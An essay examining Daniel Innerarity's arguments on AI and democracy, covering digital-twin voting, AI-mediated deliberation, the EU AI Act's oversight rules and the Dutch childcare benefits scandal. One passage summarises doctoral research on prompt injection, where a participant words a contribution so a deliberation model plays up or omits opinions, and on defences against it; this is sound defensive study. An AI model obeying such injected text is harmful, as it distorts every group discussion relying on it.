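César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposes in *Augmented Democracy* to give every citizen a digital twin, a software agent that learns its owner's views and predicts how they would vote on each bill. He thinks direct democracy has failed because people have too little time and attention. Madrid lets residents decide how to spend about €30 million, but only a few proposals receive more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website has put senate bills to the public for more than a decade and gets only a few thousand votes on each. A twin could follow hundreds of bills, and its owner would no longer have to accept a party's whole programme to get the parts they like.

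Hidalgo's safeguards address several of Innerarity's complaints about recommendation systems. Citizens would supply their data voluntarily, choose an algorithm from an open market and correct the twin when it got their views wrong. He proposes only unofficial trials with no legal effect, and hopes the predicted votes will start debates. He also leaves room for compromise. If 30% of people support a bill, 25% reject it and the rest abstain, somebody has to rewrite it until it wins enough support.

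Innerarity responded to the idea in January 2024, in a debate with the philosopher Theodore Lechterman. According to gutierrez-rubi.es' *¿La IA salvará la democracia o la destruirá?* (2024), a consultancy's notes on the event, Lechterman described avatars that would replace politicians and negotiate policy among themselves, which goes well beyond the trials that Hidalgo proposes. Innerarity replied that knowing everyone's preferences does not produce an agreement, since experts often know each other's positions and still need politicians to negotiate a deal. He added that democracy requires a public space in which people can compare their interests and reach common decisions. He conceded that his position could change if AI models that include emotions succeed. Their success could weaken his point about negotiation, which depends on what software can do, but not his point about public space.

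Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested a simple version of the twins in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, together with details such as age, education and political orientation, then had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to predict better than the assumption that left-wing volunteers always chose Lula's proposals and conservatives always chose Bolsonaro's. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree.

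Those models are old, and a twin with detailed information about its owner would probably do better. But even a perfect score would mean only that the twin reproduced opinions its owner already held. If a good argument changed the twin's position but its owner never heard that argument, the researchers would have to count the change as an error. An elected representative also votes without asking each citizen first, but she has to defend her vote in public, and her opponents can change her mind. This objection largely doesn't apply to Hidalgo's trials, because the citizen still has the last word. It would apply to a twin with a binding vote unless the owner regularly read and reconsidered what the twin did, which would take up the time the twin was supposed to save.

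### Software that helps citizens deliberate

Language models can also help people reach a view together. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind reported on the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who based legitimacy on reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might support. The members then criticised the draft they ranked highest, and the system revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

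These participants formed and revised their own judgements, which Innerarity says recommendation systems prevent. However, they wrote to a machine instead of talking to each other, and the machine determined how each person's view was presented to the group.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis at Toulouse, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examines how someone could exploit that position. In a prompt injection, an attacker words a contribution so that the model treats it as an instruction, for example to play up one opinion or leave out another. He simulated attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in Britain, varying the balance of opinion and the rhetorical strategy. He reports that reasoning makes the models more robust, and he tests a defence that combines detecting injections with further training. A human mediator can be biased too, but one successful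 attack could distort every discussion that relies on the same model.

The thesis also describes a use of twins that leaves the decision with voters. Gudiño-Rosero built agents from the legislative records of Swiss members of parliament and had each party's agents deliberate. He wanted to see whether their joint statements covered more of the party's internal differences than its official communications do. A voter could ask a candidate about such a statement at a campaign meeting.

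Simulated public opinion is more ambiguous. Gudiño and colleagues found that adding a model's predictions to a random sample of their volunteers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. This could make polls more accurate, although the model's weaker results for conservatives and people without a degree would need correcting. In *The Synthetic Public*, Feofanov (2026) accepts that synthetic voters save money but denies that they can legitimately express the political will of real ones. He expects trust to decline as it becomes impossible to verify whether a consensus exists, though he offers no measurements of this. His point about legitimacy also applies to ordinary polls, which can show what people probably think but don't authorise a government to act.

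### Whether a good decision needs consent

For Innerarity, only the people can give that authority. In the 2024 article he calls the ultimate argument for democracy "decisional" rather than epistemic, because citizens' power to decide matters whether they use it well or badly. Suppose software that nobody had debated made New York's families happier and its schools better mixed than any school board had. It would still lack collective authorisation, even though it used a great deal of information about individual preferences.

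Innerarity accepts that citizens could authorise algorithmic governance, but says it can be democratic only when they have expressly authorised its goals and procedures in a political act. He took a similar view in an earlier newspaper column, *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?* (Innerarity, 2022), where he wrote that people cannot fully control automatic processes, but can regard the results as their own will if they design the framework and the values.

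It is less clear how much citizens could hand over. A country might vote to let an AI write its budget and choose the budget's aims, then vote every four years on whether to continue. Innerarity's demand that everything in a democracy stay open to challenge rules out a permanent transfer, but this one is reversible. He could say that one yes-or-no vote every four years gives citizens too little control to count as self-government, though some elected governments hardly give them more. He could also doubt that the vote would stay meaningful. In the 2023 article he warns that automation may produce apolitical people who cannot understand the idea of negotiating over interests. After twenty years of automatic budgets, there might be no party left that could write one. This is a serious worry, but it is a prediction about the effects of automation, and he provides no evidence for it.

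Many people may also care less about consent than he does. In the UOC interview, he says he was surprised to meet well-educated democrats who had begun to think the Chinese model is "not so bad after all". He wants academics to make a more appealing case for procedures and other forms of legitimacy, and governments to deliver better results. In an interview published by IHU Unisinos (2025), he admits that democracies struggle with climate change and economic inequality, but denies that doing without time, people and debate would solve these problems.

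Innerarity's call for better results implies that democracy may need good results to survive, even if it doesn't need them to be legitimate. If legitimacy comes from what citizens authorise, as he holds, and most of them would rather authorise whoever gets results, he can't overrule them in the name of democracy. He can still try to persuade them and insist that they keep the power to change their minds.

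## What the thesis asks of European AI regulation, and its reception

Innerarity expects governments to keep automating their decisions. "It's coming. It's unstoppable," he says of algorithmic governance in the UOC interview. Since he rejects a moratorium and finds ethics codes too weak, he has to explain how a democracy can control systems it will use anyway.

### Delegation as a form of control

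*Controlling the desire for control* (Innerarity, 2022) compares machines with politicians. It follows the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who links fear of technology with populism. People hand a task to a machine or a representative because they expect a better result than they could get alone. They want the task back when they find that they can't follow what the machine or the representative is doing. Di Nucci calls this the "control paradox". According to the summary on the bookselling site AbeBooks, people often introduce technology to gain control over a task, and then fear losing control to it.

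*Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (Urteaga, 2026) summarises the three steps of the argument about delegation in the ninth chapter of Innerarity's book. People increasingly delegate decisions to machines. They then try to control what they have delegated, but this control has limits and can backfire. Finally, Innerarity asks how far, and under what conditions, delegation can itself be a form of control.

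Suppose a city lets software run its traffic lights. Officials no longer decide when each light turns green, but the council may control traffic better than before if it can set a maximum waiting time for pedestrians, check whether the software keeps to it and replace the software if it doesn't. An official who insisted on approving every green light would control individual junctions but could no longer manage traffic across the city.

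The comparison with politicians is weaker when something goes wrong. A member of parliament can explain her vote, and citizens can put pressure on her because she wants to keep her seat. With software, they can put pressure only on the people who bought it, who may not understand it much better than the citizens do.

### Why he doubts that every decision needs a human

Many proposals for controlling AI require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each automated decision or can stop it. A section of Innerarity's book is titled "Demasiados humanos en el *loop*" (too many humans in the loop). In *Las máquinas, las instituciones y la democracia*, Innerarity (2023) sees the demand for people in every automated process as part of a general wish to do without intermediaries, like the wish to verify all information for oneself. He grants that trust in machines and institutions is often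 unwarranted, but thinks a complex world forces people to trust them more.

There are practical reasons to share his doubts. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the better an automatic system works, the less practice its human supervisors get, even though they must take over in the hardest cases. An official who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a day may hardly read the next one.

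A human decision isn't always kinder than an automated one, and someone who faces a hostile clerk may prefer a program. In his book, Innerarity takes the phrase "right to a human decision" from the legal scholar Aziz Huq. He writes that this right responds to a desire for self-determination but also causes a great deal of domination.

Yet Innerarity tells the UOC interviewer that democratic AI would need "explicit, and even political, human intervention" throughout its life cycle. The two views are compatible if people decide what a system is for, how engineers build it and whether to keep using it, without approving each result. Anyone the system treats wrongly would still need somebody to appeal to.

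### Three kinds of opacity

People can intervene sensibly in a system only if they understand enough about it. Innerarity distinguishes intentional, objective and emergent opacity. In the ordinary sense of these words, opacity is intentional when a company or ministry hides how its software works, and objective when the software is too complex to follow even if nobody hides anything. Emergent opacity develops as a system learns and interacts with its surroundings, so its designers could not have described its behaviour in advance. Jenna Burrell had drawn a similar distinction in *How the machine thinks* (2016), but her list includes technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code.

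In the UOC interview, Innerarity asks for the appropriate level of transparency for each type of opacity. He doesn't specify the levels there, but the distinction suggests some. A disclosure law can end secrecy by forcing a ministry to publish its contracts and code. Publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would explain almost nothing, so complexity calls for specialists who test the system and report what it does. If the system keeps changing, they have to test it again.

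In *Making the black box society transparent*, Innerarity (2021) concludes that people can understand such systems only collectively, not individually. This is a good reason not to rely on individual explanations alone. An auditor with 10,000 files can tell whether a program treats families of foreign origin more harshly, but a family that loses a benefit cannot tell this from even a clear letter about its own case.

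### Parliaments and the UNESCO report

Innerarity also wants to "parliamentarise" digitalisation, which means subjecting data and algorithms to the kind of debate that parliaments hold about other uses of power. As Urteaga summarises the relevant chapter, these technologies escape criticism because they look neutral and make suggestions rather than give orders. Many also seem too complicated to regulate and too powerful to refuse. Innerarity proposes treating algorithms as democratic revolutions treated rulers, by dividing their power, limiting how long it lasts and exposing it to criticism.

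In his report for UNESCO, Innerarity turns some of these ideas into advice for governments. He recommends regular dialogue with national and regional parliaments, mainly through their science and technology committees. He also wants parliamentary "committees for the future" to look ahead so that AI rules don't become obsolete too soon. Early drafts of the AI Act, for example, overlooked generative AI, which became a key topic in the final negotiations.

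The report also calls for independent oversight that starts before a system causes harm, because large companies can usually afford fines and the damage often cannot be undone. It recommends that automated decisions be explainable and open to challenge, and that audits of algorithms be one way for the people to exercise their sovereignty. Innerarity assigns this supervision to public agencies, civil society organisations and companies' ethics committees. Other recommendations concern labels for AI-generated products, digital literacy, diversity among developers and the treatment of data as a public good.

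Innerarity also answers a familiar argument against regulation, under which there is never a right time to regulate. Opponents first say that rules would stifle a young technology. Once the technology is everywhere, they say its popularity proves that consumers have accepted it.

Many of these proposals could appear in any international report on AI. A more distinctive one is that public discussion of data should consider whether some applications need to be stopped or rejected. However, the report doesn't propose giving parliamentary committees the power to do this. A committee can question a minister about software that looks for benefit fraud, but unless the ministry needs the committee's approval beforehand, the committee may hear of the software only after something has gone wrong.

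### What European law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risks. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its results, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on machines, which addresses the danger that they will simply approve everything.

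Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

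The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

As of December 2026, the requirements of Article 14 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to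 the Act.

A separate proposal would amend the GDPR and other EU laws, but it still had to go through the legislative process when the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reviewed it on 1 July.

Innerarity estimates four years for passing the Act and two more for implementing it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the proposal to 2021 and the published law to July 2024, little more than three years later. His four-year figure is about right only if he counts from the Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020. Implementation is taking longer than he expected, since the Act will not take full effect until 2028.

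The actual dates strengthen Innerarity's point that six months is too short for lawmakers, but they also strengthen the case for a longer pause. If rules take seven years from proposal to full effect, people who rely on regulation instead of a pause need to explain what will protect the public in the meantime.

### Where the law treats a political choice as technical

The Act meets several of Innerarity's demands. Providers must check high-risk systems before putting them on the market, which fits his call for oversight in advance. The Act's bans show that a legislature can reject an application outright. Before public bodies first use many of these systems, they must assess how the systems could affect fundamental rights. People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

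The Act has far fewer rules on who chooses a system's goals. It treats AI systems that assign pupils to schools as high-risk. If a European city bought one, the supplier would have to examine the data, document the design and make human oversight possible. But the Act would not require anyone to vote on whether family preferences should outweigh social mixing. If people had written all the software's rules, it might fall outside the Act's definition of AI, although the choice between family preferences and social mixing would be the same.

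Technical standards raise a related problem. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. The standards are supposed to turn legal requirements into processes companies can follow. Much of this is ordinary engineering, such as how a system should record its operations, but a standard may also influence which errors a company measures and how much oversight it considers sufficient. The COMPAS dispute showed that people can agree on all the figures and still disagree about which errors matter most.

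Elected politicians in the European Parliament and national ministers argued over which uses of AI the Act should ban and which it should call high-risk. Those were political decisions in Innerarity's sense, so it would be unfair to conclude that the EU has turned politics into engineering. The Act also leaves national parliaments room to debate whether their own tax offices should use risk-scoring software at all. Much of his complaint would be better addressed to parliaments that don't hold that debate.

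The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Act for the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Innerarity would add political debate to the duties she already finds excessive. A parliament could not debate every program a ministry buys, so he needs a way to select the ones that matter. The Act's list of high-risk uses would be a reasonable place to start.

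### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the UOC interview, Innerarity mentions a Dutch benefits system that mistook migrants' language errors for fraud, almost certainly a reference to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, as fraudsters. Some lost their homes or fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

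From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score. An official reviewed the applications with high scores but was not told why the model had scored them that way. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority had already concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

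A parliamentary inquiry put much of the blame on people and laws in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). Officials had treated whole groups of parents as suspects. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who could not prove a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit.

Innerarity is right that minor mistakes had terrible consequences and that migrants suffered especially. But he says that the system rejected an application, whereas many families' ordeal began when the authority demanded back money it had already paid. He also leaves out the use of nationality, a more serious fault than the failure to recognise poor Dutch. Above all, he says that a human would have understood immediately, but humans did review the files and did not prevent the injustice. The case is therefore poor evidence that human common sense is superior,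 though it supports his doubts about placing a human in every decision.

An independent audit before the model went into use would probably have helped most, because anyone who examined its inputs could have seen that it used nationality and asked why. Greater openness would have helped too, because parents who requested their files sometimes received largely blacked-out pages. From December 2027, Article 14 would require the system's designers to enable the reviewing official to interpret a score. Article 22 might have done little on its own, since the authority could have pointed to the official who reviewed each file.

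It is harder to say whether parliamentary debate would have helped. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, did much to expose the scandal. But parliament had also passed the strict law and pressed for tough action against fraud, so a debate before the model's introduction might have approved it. The inquiry criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the government. Parliament was more useful when it reopened the matter, years after the harm began. The case supports Innerarity's demand that decisions remain open to revision more than it supports any hope that democratic debate will choose good goals in the first place.

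### Reviews, debates and policy

The book has been well received, though some of the praise comes from people connected to its publisher, Galaxia Gutenberg. It won the Eugenio Trías prize, which Galaxia Gutenberg awards together with a centre at Pompeu Fabra University. The philosopher Victoria Camps chaired the jury, whose members included the publisher's director, Joan Tarrida.

Urteaga, who teaches at Innerarity's university, published his review in the journal *Athenea Digital* in January 2026. He goes through the book chapter by chapter, praises its analytical rigour and calls it essential reading. He says it raises more questions than it answers categorically, but he doesn't consider this a flaw, and he disputes none of the book's arguments.

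Innerarity's ideas have also reached Brazil, where the site IHU Unisinos published a Portuguese translation of Silverio's interview two days after the original appeared. In the UOC interview, the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal asks more sceptical questions, such as whether many citizens share Innerarity's idea of democracy as a way to correct human error. He defends the idea but doesn't say how many people hold it.

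Theodore Lechterman challenged Innerarity more directly in their debate of January 2024. Lechterman discussed Hidalgo's avatars and also described an "algocracy", in which an AI trained on all the knowledge of human history would make political decisions and consult people at its discretion. He accepted that this would not be a democracy and suggested the objection that the machine would dominate citizens. The notes by gutierrez-rubi.es record Innerarity's replies to the avatars and to a proposal for government by preference data, but no specific reply to the algocracy. This gap is unfortunate because an AI that decides well without popular authorisation is the case that separates Innerarity's argument about competence from his argument about consent.

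Scholars have been slower to test the thesis, and a sustained critical exchange over its premises has yet to develop.

Innerarity has clear ties to institutions. The Spanish government helped fund his chair in Florence, UNESCO commissioned his report, and the chair's advisory board included Emilia Gómez, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. These ties do not show that the institutions followed his advice. The report carries UNESCO's usual notice that the opinions in it are the author's and do not commit the organisation. Innerarity also builds on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which its member states adopted in 2021, three years before the report.

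Innerarity has no documented influence on a legal rule. No committee report, drafting record or similar document adopting one of his proposals has come to light for the EU, the Council of Europe or Spain. He can hardly have inspired the two provisions closest to his concerns, because the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and the Commission included an article on human oversight in its 2021 proposal, both before he published most of his work on AI and democracy.
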